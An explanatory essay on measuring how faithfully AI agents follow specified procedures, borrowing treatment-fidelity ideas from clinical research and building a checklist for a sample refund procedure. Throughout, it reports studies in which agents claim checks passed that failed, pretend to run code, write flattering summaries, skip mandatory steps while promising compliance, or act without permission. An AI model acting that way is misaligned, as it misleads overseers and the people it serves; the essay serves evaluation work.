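# Measuring how faithfully AI agents follow a specified procedure

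## What procedural fidelity means and why task success does not show it

Procedural fidelity is the degree to which an AI agent followed the steps, order and conditions specified for a task. Task success concerns only the result. Clinical researchers have spent decades on the similar problem of whether therapists and other providers deliver a treatment as its designers described it, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

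*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of customer-service tasks in regulated industries, describes two agents that handle the same complaint. A customer tells her bank about a transaction she did not authorise. This bank requires written confirmation of such complaints, so under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic fund transfers, it must tell her about the requirement when she complains and give her the address to write to. Both agents file the same dispute with the same details, but only the first gives her this notice. The two disputes are identical in the bank's database, even though the second agent's customer does not know that she has to confirm her complaint in writing.

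### Agents, runs and records

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. It might query a database, run code or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, passes it instructions, executes its calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. If a step of the procedure is missing, the model may never have made the call, or the harness may have failed to execute it.

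A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the stop. A record is what someone keeps of the run: the tool calls with their arguments and results, the messages, the changes of state, the times. (Many evaluators say "trial" for a run, an awkward word next to clinical research, and "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory" for a record.)

The result is the state of the world when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the result is whether the reservation exists in the database. An evaluator can judge the result by looking at the database, but to judge the procedure they have to go through the record of the run and know what should be in it. Checking the result is much easier to automate, which probably partly explains why most agent benchmarks check only that.

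Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 tasks, for 840 runs in all. The agent reached the right result in 582 runs (69%) but also met every process requirement in only 116 (14%), so four out of five successful runs contained at least one violation. In 329 of these 466 faulty runs, only a language model judging the records found a violation. The judge agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 runs, but the team had used those runs to refine it, so agreement on new runs could be lower. When the judge failed a run, however, the expert agreed about 95% of the time. Errors at that rate would only slightly narrow the gap between task success and procedural fidelity.

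*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents on 47 simulated cases of patient advocacy, such as getting a walker paid for and delivered. It grades them with a program instead of model judges. As the agent takes each action, the program checks whether the agent has permission, whether it has evidence for what it asserts, and whether the rules of the case forbid the action. Of 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a rule, most often because the agent lacked a necessary permission. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of three models' successes on τ-bench, an older customer-service benchmark.

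The 28% and 80% figures do not measure the same thing. CXBench fails a run on any adverse finding, however minor, and its rules cover what the agent says to the customer as well as what it does. BABA-Bench does not grade 134 rules of conduct that would require someone to interpret the conversation. The rate depends on the agent, the procedure and the checker. Still, all of these studies found rates too high for task success to be used as a measure of fidelity.

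Following the procedure closely doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. On one research question in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the agent with the highest score for following the procedure, 97 out of 100, got the answer wrong. Another of the three agents tested answered correctly without using the mandatory calculation tool.

### Treatment fidelity

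Clinical researchers became interested in fidelity because they could not tell from outcome data alone why a treatment appeared to fail. Suppose a trial compares a course of counselling with usual care and finds no difference. The counselling may not work, or the counsellors may have dropped half the exercises, in which case the trial did not test the counselling as designed.

*The CONSIDER Intervention Fidelity Framework for Complex Interventions in Healthcare* (Páez, Nunan and colleagues, 2024) defines fidelity as the correspondence between the intervention that researchers planned and the one that providers delivered. When a treatment might have worked but poor delivery produces a null finding, the mistake is called a Type III error, by extension from false positives (Type I) and false negatives (Type II). Fixsen, Van Dyke and Blase (2026), in *A general framework for fidelity assessment*,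 quote the methodologists Yeaton and Sechrest as saying that if providers do not use a treatment with integrity, "its failure to have any effects becomes totally uninteresting". Positive findings can also mislead, because the benefit may come from something the providers added.

Therapists often treat problem gambling with motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that works on the patient's own reasons to change, and several trials had reported benefits. Diotaiuti, Palombo and Mancone (2026) report in *PATH-G* that a later systematic review found no trial that had established that its therapists delivered motivational interviewing. The reviewers concluded that earlier estimates of its separate effect may be too high, and Diotaiuti and colleagues now rate the evidence as provisional. By contrast, in a trial of group problem-solving with Syrian refugees that Fixsen and colleagues cite,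 assessors put fidelity at 78%, and depression and anxiety did not improve. That null result is informative because most of the treatment reached the participants.

Three terms recur in this literature. *Adherence* is whether the provider did what the treatment prescribes and avoided what it rules out. *Competence* is how skilfully the provider did it. *Differentiation* is whether the groups in a trial received different treatments, which they may not if therapists in the comparison group drift into the same techniques. Fixsen and colleagues describe a study of addiction treatment in which observers rated adherence and competence separately. The observers used a list of ten things that motivational interviewing calls for and ten that go against it, such as unsolicited advice. For each item on the first list, they also rated the therapist's skill from 1 to 7. A therapist can deliver a step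 without doing it competently, but must deliver it for competence to be possible.

*Enhancing treatment fidelity in health behavior change studies* (Bellg, Resnick and colleagues, 2004), written for the Behavior Change Consortium of the US National Institutes of Health, widened the idea to the whole conduct of a study. It defines treatment fidelity as all the methods researchers use to monitor and improve the reliability and validity of a behavioural intervention, and sorts these methods into five domains. In the table below, the middle column explains each domain, following *A protocol for monitoring fidelity of a preconception-life course intervention*, the plan of a South African trial that used the scheme. The last column applies each domain to the bank's agent.

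| Domain | In a trial | Nearest counterpart for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The theory behind the treatment, its intended content and dose | How the bank wrote the procedure |
| Training | How providers learn the treatment and keep up their skill | The model's training, its instructions |
| Delivery | Whether providers give the treatment as specified | Whether the agent gave the notice, at the right point |
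| Receipt | Whether participants understand it and can use the skills in the session | Whether the customer understood the notice |
| Enactment | Whether participants use the skills in their own lives | Whether she writes the letter |

A score across all five domains can be hard to interpret. In *The Methodological Quality and Intervention Fidelity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, Afsharnejad, Black and colleagues (2023) applied a 30-item checklist built on the scheme to 18 trials of social-skills groups for autistic adolescents. Most of the trials had good methods by ordinary standards but medium to low fidelity. However, only nine of the 30 items concern delivery, and any item the article does not report scores zero, so a low total can reflect incomplete reporting as well as poor practice.

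Other researchers have shortened the list. *Fidelity considerations in translational research*, a paper on a trial of dietitian counselling, notes that Gearing and colleagues moved enactment from fidelity to efficacy, reasoning that a patient may be unable or unwilling to use a skill that the clinician taught faithfully. Fixsen and colleagues shortened the list much further, defining fidelity as the extent to which people use an innovation's essential components in practice, where a component is essential if the innovation would no longer be the same innovation without it. This definition excludes training, which is a means to fidelity; design, which comes earlier, when developers work out what the components are; and differentiation, which a good fidelity measure makes possible.

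Fixsen and colleagues keep three dimensions of fidelity. *Context* is the set of conditions that must be in place beforehand, such as staff qualifications, equipment and scheduling. *Content* is whether the essential components are present and the forbidden ones absent, which is close to adherence. *Competence* keeps its usual meaning. An assessor can assess each dimension by observing directly, reviewing records, or asking people who dealt with the provider. Fixsen and colleagues leave out asking the provider because they consider self-report unreliable. They are also wary of records. Before anyone scores a form, they want evidence that a tick on it corresponds to something the practitioner did.

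In practice, most fidelity data concern delivery. Martin, Moser and colleagues (2025) cover only delivery in their guideline for reporting fidelity data, *Fidelity of intervention delivery in psychosocial and behavioral programs (FIPP)*. They explain that researchers and practitioners mostly collect delivery data because they need them to understand how and why a programme works.

### Protocol deviations

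Clinical research has a second tradition, which grew out of regulation and has little connection to the first. A trial protocol specifies not only the treatment but also who may enter the trial, how they consent, and which tests they undergo and when. Investigators have to document departures from the protocol, such as a missed blood test, a dose given a week late, or a participant who never met the entry criteria.

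In clinical research, regulators and ethics committees look at individual departures from the protocol, whereas fidelity researchers usually measure the degree of adherence. Regulators and ethics committees care most about whether an event could have affected someone's safety or rights, or the reliability of the data (the formal definitions differ somewhat between authorities). An average can hide such events. A hospital that performs 99% of the protocol's steps but enrols one patient without consent has an excellent adherence score despite a serious problem. Someone who assesses agents therefore needs both a score and a list of events. The bank's missing notice, for example, may be only one step among a dozen, so an agent that omits it could still score well.

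### What carries over to agents

Delivery, adherence and content apply to agents almost unchanged. Competence is harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether a notice that the agent buried in a long paragraph counts as a notice. Context corresponds to the tools and permissions that the agent had during the run. If the tool for sending notices was down, the missing notice is still an omission, but the tool caused it, not the agent. Differentiation matters only when an evaluator compares two procedures, or an agent with a procedure against an agent without one. Training and design are better left out of the measurement, for the reason Fixsen and colleagues give. Receipt and enactment mostly describe the customer.

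Moving from clinical trials to agents changes the purpose of measuring fidelity more than it changes the parts measured. In a trial, researchers measure fidelity so that they can draw sound conclusions about a treatment. For an agent, following the procedure is often itself a requirement. The bank owes its customer the notice whether or not it affects the dispute. This undermines a standard clinical test of fidelity measures. Fixsen and colleagues judge a measure by its correlation with outcomes and look for about 0.70. But a measure could accurately record whether agents give the notice and have zero correlation with correctly filed disputes, since the filing does not depend on the notice.

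The clinical logic applies unchanged to some agents. *Beyond Execution* (2026) deals with agents that carry out scientific experiments. When an experiment is hard to run, such an agent may use a smaller dataset or fewer training steps and report the result as if nothing had changed. A reader can then conclude very little from a report that the method failed, for the reason Yeaton and Sechrest gave.

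Some procedures are only a means to a result. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, in a flight-booking test, found a loophole in the airline's policy, failed the test as written, and left the customer better off than the expected solution would have. If a procedure's owner cares only about the result, a departure that improves the result is hardly a fault, and fidelity matters mainly for diagnosis. The owner has to decide whether the procedure is of this kind, preferably before the runs, because the record of a run can't show this.

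Agents are also easier to study than therapists, because an agent can repeat the same case from the start, while a therapist cannot repeat a first session with the same patient. Vasudevan and colleagues ran every model three times on every case and logged all the actions, at an average cost of between $0.20 and $5.46 per run depending on the model. Their results show that one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes without breaking a rule in 52.5% of its runs, but it did so in all three runs on only 27.7% of the cases.

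The log is a better source than most clinical records, provided that the harness writes it. But the model also sends messages, summarises its work and declares steps complete, so it may both act and describe its own actions. *AgentLens* (2026) summarises 32 reviews of coding-agent runs. At least ten of these reviews found failures of verification, including agents that reported that all checks had passed when some had failed or the tools for them were missing. One of the agents that Gritta and colleagues tested pretended to run code. Cao and colleagues therefore score what an agent did separately from what it reported doing, and count a mismatch as a separate violation.

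By the clinical standard, the tool log is observation and the agent's closing summary is self-report, even when both are in the same file. But the log can miss steps. If a procedure tells the agent to consider whether the customer's complaint came in time, the agent may do so without calling any tool, and the log will look the same as if the agent had skipped the step.

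## Turning a written procedure into items that can be checked

The wording of a procedure partly determines what an evaluator can measure. If the bank wants to know whether its agent considered the date of a complaint, it can tell the agent to look up the date with a tool, so that the lookup appears in the log.

A small refund procedure is enough to show the rest of the work. Suppose a shop's agent has these instructions:

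> Authenticate the customer and open the order. If it is eligible, calculate the refund and confirm it with the customer. Refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval. Issue the refund and write a case note.

A customer wants her money back for a $620 order.

### From sentences to steps

The procedure's four sentences contain eight steps: (1) authenticate the customer, (2) open the order, (3) check eligibility, (4) calculate the refund, (5) get the customer's confirmation, (6) get a supervisor's approval above $500, (7) issue the refund and (8) write a case note. Each step is a single action, so a rater can answer yes or no. The sentence about calculating and confirming the refund becomes two steps because an agent can do the first without the second. The text mentions eligibility only as a condition, but checking it is a step because the agent can't apply the condition otherwise.

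Fidelity researchers do the same with treatment manuals. Walton, Spector and colleagues (2019), in *Developing quality fidelity and engagement measures for complex health interventions*, describe a five-step method: review existing measures, mark every component in the manual that the provider must deliver, arrange the components into a checklist with definitions and examples, ask future users for comments, and pilot the checklist until raters agree. When two researchers first applied the checklists for a dementia programme to transcripts of its three sessions, they agreed on only 50% to 59% of the items. Reaching good agreement took another 12 to 14 transcripts of each session and repeated rewriting of the guidelines.

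A language model can do the first pass. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a model to extract rules from an agent's instructions. From one airline's customer-service policy, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the sequence of its actions. The model was instructed to extract only what the text states. When the researchers spot-checked ten rules from a telecom policy, all ten came from the text, but one was missing its condition. An error like that can produce many false violations. If "above $500" were dropped from step 6, every smaller refund made without an approval would be counted as a violation.

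Long lists of rules also tend to overlap. AgentPex may file "don't message the user and call a tool at the same time" as both a message rule and a sequence rule, so an agent that breaks it once loses points twice. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) merges duplicates when converting policy documents into rules. For example, it combines the EU AI Act's duty to document that other data would not suffice with its duty to record why sensitive data were necessary.

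AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task and flags departures from it. In one run, the agent cancelled the correct two flight bookings, but AgentPex flagged it for not looking them up again afterwards. A second lookup is sensible, but the requirement came from the predicted plan. Unless the airline's policy also requires it, such an item measures how closely the agent matches another model's predicted plan rather than how faithfully it follows the procedure.

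### Settling what the text leaves open

People who write procedures for colleagues leave out what their colleagues know. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of industrial standard operating procedures, reproduces a clinic's patient-registration procedure in which staff verify the patient's insurance at step 4 and again at step 6. The procedure omits how to verify the insurance and why staff do it twice, so a rater could not tell whether one verification satisfies both steps.

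*Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval, which leaves some readers unsure about an expense of exactly $250. The refund procedure has the same problem at $500. It also leaves unclear whether the limit applies to the price of the order or to the refund, and whether an agent needs approval if it pays $620 as two refunds of $310. In what follows, the limit applies to the total refund due on the order, and a refund of exactly $500 needs no approval.

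Nakayama's team has a model examine each procedure on five points before automating it: what triggers it, what inputs it needs, whether its steps and branches are unambiguous, what it should produce, and what to do when something goes wrong. If a point is unclear, the model prompts a person to clarify it. The answers should go into both the agent's instructions and the evaluator's checklist, or the evaluator will check the agent against rules it never received. If a company later raises its limit from $250 to $300 and generates new instructions from the revised procedure, the answers will be lost unless someone has kept them separately.

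Some sentences can't become items until someone rewrites them. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of statements containing "sometimes", which neither require nor forbid anything.

Each remaining item is required, forbidden or optional. Many procedure writers mark the difference with the keywords MUST, MUST NOT and MAY from RFC 2119, an internet standards document, which also uses SHOULD for recommendations. The procedure's owner has to use these keywords literally. Sharma's team found agents that skipped a mandatory calculator and did the arithmetic in their reply, which is a deviation only if the owner really requires the calculator. In the refund procedure, all eight steps are required whenever they apply. Asking why the customer is returning the goods is optional. Refunding an ineligible order or paying more than the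 refund due is forbidden.

Numbered steps suggest an order, often a stricter one than the owner needs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, the forerunner of a benchmark called SOPBench (not to be confused with SOP-Bench), distinguish conditions that must all hold from chains that the agent must verify in sequence, and from alternatives of which one is enough, such as a password or a social security number. For the refund, the customer needs to know the amount before she can confirm it, and both the confirmation and the approval must come before the payment. The agent may get those two in either order. (Evaluators who want a program to check the order can write it in temporal logic, a formal notation for sequences of events.)

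| Step | Applies | Must come after | Evidence in the record | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate the customer | Always | – | Identity check with a positive result | Yes |
| 2. Open the order | If authenticated | 1 | Lookup of the right order | No |
| 3. Check eligibility | If authenticated | 2 | Eligibility check and its result | Yes |
| 4. Calculate the refund | If eligible | 3 | Calculator call with the order's figures | No |
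| 5. Get the customer's confirmation | If eligible | 4 | Message stating the amount, and a reply that accepts it | Yes |
| 6. Get a supervisor's approval | If eligible and the refund due is above $500 | 4 | Entry in the approval system, with the amount | Yes |
| 7. Issue the refund | If confirmed and, where necessary, approved | 5, and 6 if it applies | Payment call with a positive result | No |
| 8. Write a case note | Always | All other applicable steps | Saved note | No |

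### Naming the evidence

Most written procedures have no equivalent of the evidence column. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) converts procedures into pseudo-code in which every rule comes with a way to verify it. The agent has to return the tool it used, the arguments it passed and an excerpt from the result, under the instruction "No excerpt, no verdict."

Where possible, the evidence should come from a source other than the agent's own account. For step 6, that means an entry in the approval system rather than the agent's message telling the customer that a supervisor has approved. Step 5 doesn't use a tool, so a rater must read the conversation and decide whether "ok, whatever" is a confirmation. The checklist therefore needs examples of replies that do and don't count.

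The result of a check can also depend on when it is made. An order that was eligible for a refund at step 3 is no longer eligible after step 7, because the shop has already refunded it, so a checker that looked only at the final database would mark a correct run as a failure. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) avoids this by replaying the run and testing each condition against the data as it was at the time of the call.

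### Applicable steps and the denominator

An applicable step is one that the procedure requires in a given case. All eight steps apply to the $620 order. Step 6 does not apply to a $300 order, which leaves seven. If every step counts equally, an agent that gets only the case note wrong scores 7/8 (87.5%) on the large order and 6/7 (85.7%) on the small one. An evaluator who kept eight as the denominator for the small order would have to count the absent approval as a failure (6/8, or 75%) or as a success (7/8), even though the procedure did not require it. If the order is ineligible, only steps 1, 2, 3 and 8 apply.

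The evaluator has to use the facts of the case to work out which steps apply. If the agent miscalculates the refund on the $620 order as $480 and therefore skips the approval in step 6, that step still applies.

Clinical checklists work in the same way. Smitmanis Lyle, Björkdahl and colleagues (2026), in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, studied a Swedish scheme that lets psychiatric patients admit themselves to a ward. They turned the regional guidelines into 23 yes-or-no items that a rater checks against the patient's records. Eight of them apply only to patients who have used the scheme, 27 in the pilot. Three of those eight concern discharge and drop out if the stay turns into an ordinary admission, which left 21 records for these items. The records met the eight items at rates between 62% and 85%, but only seven of the 27 met every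 item that applied. (The raters treated anything undocumented as not done.)

Counting cases where a rule doesn't apply can make compliance look much better than it is. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) divides violations by all the time steps of a drive, so a rule that rarely applies scores high almost automatically, as the paper acknowledges. Such scores can still be used to compare two systems on the same drives, but not as absolute rates. The forbidden acts in the refund procedure should likewise go in a separate list, outside the denominator, because an agent can avoid most of them by doing nothing.

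An item may also never apply. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a test of models that propose responses to security incidents, two rules never applied because none of the cases met their conditions. Someone who tests the refund agent only on orders under $500 learns nothing about how it handles approvals. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs each item applied to.

### How much the wording matters

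Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, rewrote the procedures in SOP-Bench to include MUST and SHOULD, the exact tool and parameter names for each step, decision thresholds and instructions for edge cases. Across 12 domains, the model DeepSeek V3.2 got 60.8% of tasks right with the original text and 82.6% with the rewritten one. When they counted only correct answers from runs that had called at least half of the expected tools, the increase was smaller, from 60.6% to 78.4%.

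So about four of the 22 points came from runs that reached the right answer without following most of the procedure. Schabert and Peters explain that the rewritten text let the model infer answers without calling the tools. If the shop wrote its eligibility rule into the instructions, the agent could likewise judge eligibility itself and skip the check.

An early version that added only the keywords MUST and SHOULD made a negligible difference, and appending information about the tools to the original text raised success by just 0.7 points. Putting the tool name, the threshold and the exception in the step where the agent needs them seems to help, although the experiment can't show which of the three matters most. The team also corrected errors in the rewritten procedures during pilot runs on the same tasks, so part of the gain may not carry over to new tasks.

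Rewriting a procedure doesn't help every model. On 125 banking tasks from SOPBench, the pseudo-code of Yu, Yin and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 70.4% to 86.4% but left Qwen3.7-Plus at 85.6%. The gain probably didn't come from shortcuts, because SOPBench checks the sequence of calls as well as the final state.

A low fidelity score can therefore result more from a vague procedure than from an agent's failure to follow it. Anyone who compares agents should give them all the same written procedure and publish it with the scores.

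### When nobody has listed the required steps

Requiring an agent to call only half of the expected tools is a lenient test. An agent could pass it on the $620 refund while skipping both authentication and approval. Schabert and Peters chose it because SOP-Bench supplies the correct answer for each task but doesn't list the tools the task requires. For two of the branching procedures, they had to estimate the list from the tools that most correct runs used.

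They also tried a strict test, in which a run had to call every tool on a list of required tools. Their main experiment compared agents that received the whole procedure at once with agents that received it one step at a time. Each group looked worse, by a similar margin, when the list was based on the other group's correct runs. They could have derived a neutral list from the fields of the correct answers, but only two of the 12 domains had suitable answers.

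A list drawn from runs is unreliable because it can omit steps the procedure requires. If most agents refund the right amount without authenticating the customer, authentication disappears from the list, and the agents that skipped it pass. An empty list is also a problem, because Schabert and Peters's formula gives full marks to any run with no expected tools. Such a run provides no evidence about fidelity, so an evaluator should leave it out of the average.

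### When the procedure or a tool is wrong

In SOP-Bench's warehouse procedure, the agent has to validate a package's barcode with a tool and act on the result. Because of a bug, the tool reports whether the barcode matches based on whether the purchase-order number is even. This contradicts the benchmark's answers in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that follows the procedure perfectly can't score above 58.7%. When DeepSeek V3.2 had the whole procedure in its prompt, it ignored the tool, read the match from the input data and scored 57%. When it received one step at a time, it used the tool as instructed and got a lower score, 45%, despite following the procedure more faithfully. Schabert and Peters excluded the domain from their main results.

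The written procedure can also be wrong. In the customer-service procedure, the test for whether to escalate a complaint came before the test for whether it was already resolved. In pilot runs, agents that received one step at a time scored 14 points lower than agents that could see the whole text. Putting the tests in the right order cut the gap to 4 points.

Before testing any agent, someone should carry out the procedure exactly as written on every test case, by hand or with a simple program, and compare the results with the expected answers. Tasks that every agent fails are a good place to look for faults, but universal failure doesn't prove a fault. Yu, Yin and colleagues set aside nine banking tasks, of three types, that no earlier system had passed. They confirmed a fault in the simulator for two of the types. Two similar tasks in other domains turned out to be possible.

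### Critical steps and core components

A step is critical if failing it might significantly affect someone's safety or rights, or the reliability of the result. Four steps of the refund procedure qualify. Without authentication, a stranger could see the customer's orders or take her money. Without the eligibility check, the shop may pay refunds it doesn't owe. The confirmation protects the customer's right to decide, and the approval lets the shop control large payments. Issuing the refund is not critical because task success already captures a missing refund or a wrong amount. The case note in step 8 is not critical either, since a missing note is only a nuisance, but a shop whose auditors rely on the notes might reasonably make it critical.

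Many clinical manuals similarly separate core components, which providers must keep, from components they can adapt to local conditions. *Contextual Adaptation of a Complex Intervention for the Management of Cancer Pain* defines core components as those that make the intervention work, such as scoring the pain and reassessing it after treatment, while the chart for vital signs is adaptable. In the gambling protocol of Diotaiuti and colleagues, the therapist's oversight and the relapse plan are required, but a therapist may extend the 12 weeks to 16 or 20, or take diary entries by dictation. *School-Based Intervention Programs* recommends choosing core components based on the programme's theory, its presumed mechanism and, where available, evidence linking particular components to outcomes.

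That method won't find the critical steps of the refund procedure. The supervisor's approval, like the bank's notice, isn't meant to produce the result, so the shop has to decide whether it is critical. The idea of adaptable components is easier to apply here. The agent can use any wording to ask for confirmation, and the checklist should make this clear so that raters don't penalise harmless variation.

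Even experts can disagree about what is essential. *Mediators implementation and delivery*, a study of a fall-prevention exercise programme, reports that the people who knew the programme best had low agreement on five proposed essential components. Observers of the classes were using two other lists, which also differed from each other, so the same class could have scored well on one list and badly on another.

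### Fixing the items before the runs

If the choice of items can change the score this much, the evaluator should choose them before seeing any results. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to drop a step that most agents failed, or to decide that it was never critical. The evaluator should also settle in advance the agent's instructions, each item's conditions, order and evidence, the list of critical steps, the versions of the tools, and how to treat missing evidence. Pilot runs are still useful for finding faults, preferably on cases that the evaluator won't use again. If a fault found later requires a change to the procedure, the evaluator should rerun every case that uses that procedure, as Schabert and Peters did, so that no score mixes two versions.

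## Keeping a record from which a run can be audited

A rater can fill in the refund checklist only if the shop has kept the evidence listed in it. For each record to keep, the table shows where it matters in the $620 refund and a deviation that a rater would miss without it.

| What to keep | Where it matters | What a rater would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The calculator call in step 4 | The agent did the arithmetic in its reply |
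| Arguments | The order number in step 2, the amount in step 6 | The agent opened the wrong order, or asked the supervisor to approve $480 |
| Result | The identity check in step 1 | The check failed and the agent carried on |
| Time and sequence | The approval in step 6, the payment in step 7 | The agent paid first and got the approval afterwards |
| State before and after | The order before step 3, the payment and the case note after steps 7 and 8 | The agent refunded an order that the shop had already refunded |
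| Messages | The amount and the customer's reply in step 5 | The agent never asked, or quoted a different amount |
| Version of the procedure | The $500 limit in step 6 | The agent worked from an outdated limit |

State needs its own entry because a successful call doesn't guarantee the intended effect. The payment tool may return "accepted" for a payment that the bank later rejects. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports for both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run, which only a record of the files could reveal.

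Timestamps can put events in the wrong order when two systems keep their own clocks. If the approval system's clock runs three minutes fast, an approval that came before the payment may seem to come after it. The harness should therefore also number the events as they happen.

The version matters once the shop changes the procedure. If the shop raises its approval limit to $700, a rater using the new text will pass last month's $620 refund even if the agent skipped an approval that was required at the time.

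### When an entry is missing

Suppose the log of the $620 refund contains no approval. There are three possible explanations, and they need different codes.

| What happened | What the rater finds | How to code it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped the step | No entry, in a log that would have caught one | Not done: a deviation |
| The agent did the step but the log missed it | No entry in the log, but an approval in the approval system | Done, with a separate note of the logging fault |
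| Nobody can tell | No entry anywhere, and signs that the records are incomplete | Cannot be judged |

A logging fault isn't a deviation by the agent, but the evaluator should still count such faults, because the log may also have missed steps that no other system can confirm.

When an agent delegates work, its own record of the run often has gaps. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to review sets of files and used their tool calls to check which files they had opened. Claude Sonnet 5 handed some of the work to subagents in 61 of 100 runs, and the software kept the subagents' calls in separate session records. The researchers merged these records before measuring anything, because a file that only a subagent had read would otherwise have looked unread.

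Yang, He and colleagues (2026) set a good precedent for the "cannot be judged" code in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They collected 395 claims that coding agents had made about their work and later withdrew or corrected when users challenged them. They left 56 of these claims unresolved, even though the agents had admitted a problem, because the records didn't show the state of the work at the time. They also didn't label a claim unfaithful merely because the agent ran no test.

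Unresolved items can change a result considerably. Say 20 refunds needed an approval. The agent got it in 15 and skipped it in two, and the records are unclear for the other three. The approval rate is 15/17 (88%) among the runs a rater can judge, but the true rate for all 20 could be from 75% to 90%. An evaluator should report the number of unclear runs and this range along with the rate.

Under some clinical checklists, including the Swedish one for patient-controlled admission, anything undocumented counts as not done. That is reasonable when documentation is itself a duty, as with the case note in step 8. For the other steps, a logging failure would count as the agent's failure. Dropping the unclear runs can also bias the results. If logs tend to break off when a run crashes, the dropped runs are probably worse than the rest.

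Gaps in logging are easier to find before the runs. If evaluators already have a script carry out the procedure on every test case to check the expected answers, they can also use it to check that every applicable step appears in the log. After that, if an entry is missing from a run's log, the agent usually skipped that step.

### The agent's own account

Most agents end a run with a summary of what they did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the logs in a collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. The average summary referred to about one action in eleven. A model that saw only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it just had to name types of action, such as reading or writing a file.

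An agent can honestly leave steps out of its summary, since few developers want a list of every file it opened. A rater therefore can't conclude that the agent skipped a step because the summary doesn't mention it. The summaries gave about equally little detail whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a lack of detail isn't a warning sign either. More worryingly, the further agents departed from their own stated plans, the more their summaries resembled the plan rather than the work. If the same holds for procedures that someone else wrote, summaries will be least accurate in the runs with the most deviations.

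Summaries also contain false claims. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from randomly chosen sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The errors mostly make the agent's work look better than it was. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a rater can usually believe an agent that admits skipping a step, and should look for evidence when it claims to have done one.

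Hospitals have the same problem with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, report that the patient notes at their hospital showed 100% compliance, but observers who watched the operations found 3.5%. After the hospital redesigned the form and coached its staff, observed compliance rose to 63%. The notes could not have shown this improvement because they already showed 100%.

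Other hospitals had smaller gaps. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, scored the quality of checklist completion in 45 gynaecological operations at 89% from the medical records and 47% from video. The teams went through the first two parts of the checklist in every operation, so much of the difference must lie in how thoroughly they did it. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a US hospital that reported 97.6% compliance, although audio recordings showed that teams executed the checklist precisely in only 73.6% of cases. These studies measured somewhat different things, but the gaps vary too much to correct a self-reported rate by subtracting a standard amount.

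### The Compliance Gap study

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares the method agents promise to follow with the method recorded in the log. In the main task, the agent has to read 50 files individually, but it has a tool that can process them all in one call. In other tasks, it has to report on each file before opening the next, compare three sources, mask personal data before analysing it, or record a reason for each decision.

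The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the agent claims in its text to follow the instruction, minus the share in which the log shows that it did. With the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method in all ten sessions and followed it in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. None of the six models read any files individually in the 60 default sessions.

Comparing how often an agent promises to follow a procedure with how often it actually follows it can hide mismatches in individual runs. If an agent breaks its promise in five of ten runs and follows the procedure without promising to in the other five, both rates are 50% and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero for an agent that never promises and never complies. Evaluators should therefore check the promise against the log in each run, and report the compliance rate separately.

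The 0% figure also depends on the prompt. Shin describes the task as reading each file individually but gives the default wording as "check these files". If the agents saw nothing more specific, a batch call hardly violated their instructions. When the prompt told them not to read in batches, four of the six models read between 90% and 100% of the files individually, but Llama 3.3 70B read only 10% that way and GPT-4o stayed at 0%. In a separate experiment, a single correction during the session made the agents comply in all 30 default sessions.

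Removing the batch tool raised average compliance across three models from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini rose to 100%, and Llama to 24%. The result shows that the first two could read the files one at a time. It is weak evidence that they became more obedient, because without the batch tool the prescribed method was the obvious way left to do the task.

The batch tool can't explain everything, because the privacy task had no such tool and the agents still skipped the masking step in 96% of sessions. By contrast, they recorded their reasons in 97% of sessions when asked to. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards what people can see in the text, which includes reasons but not the order of tool calls. That is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it by varying the reward.

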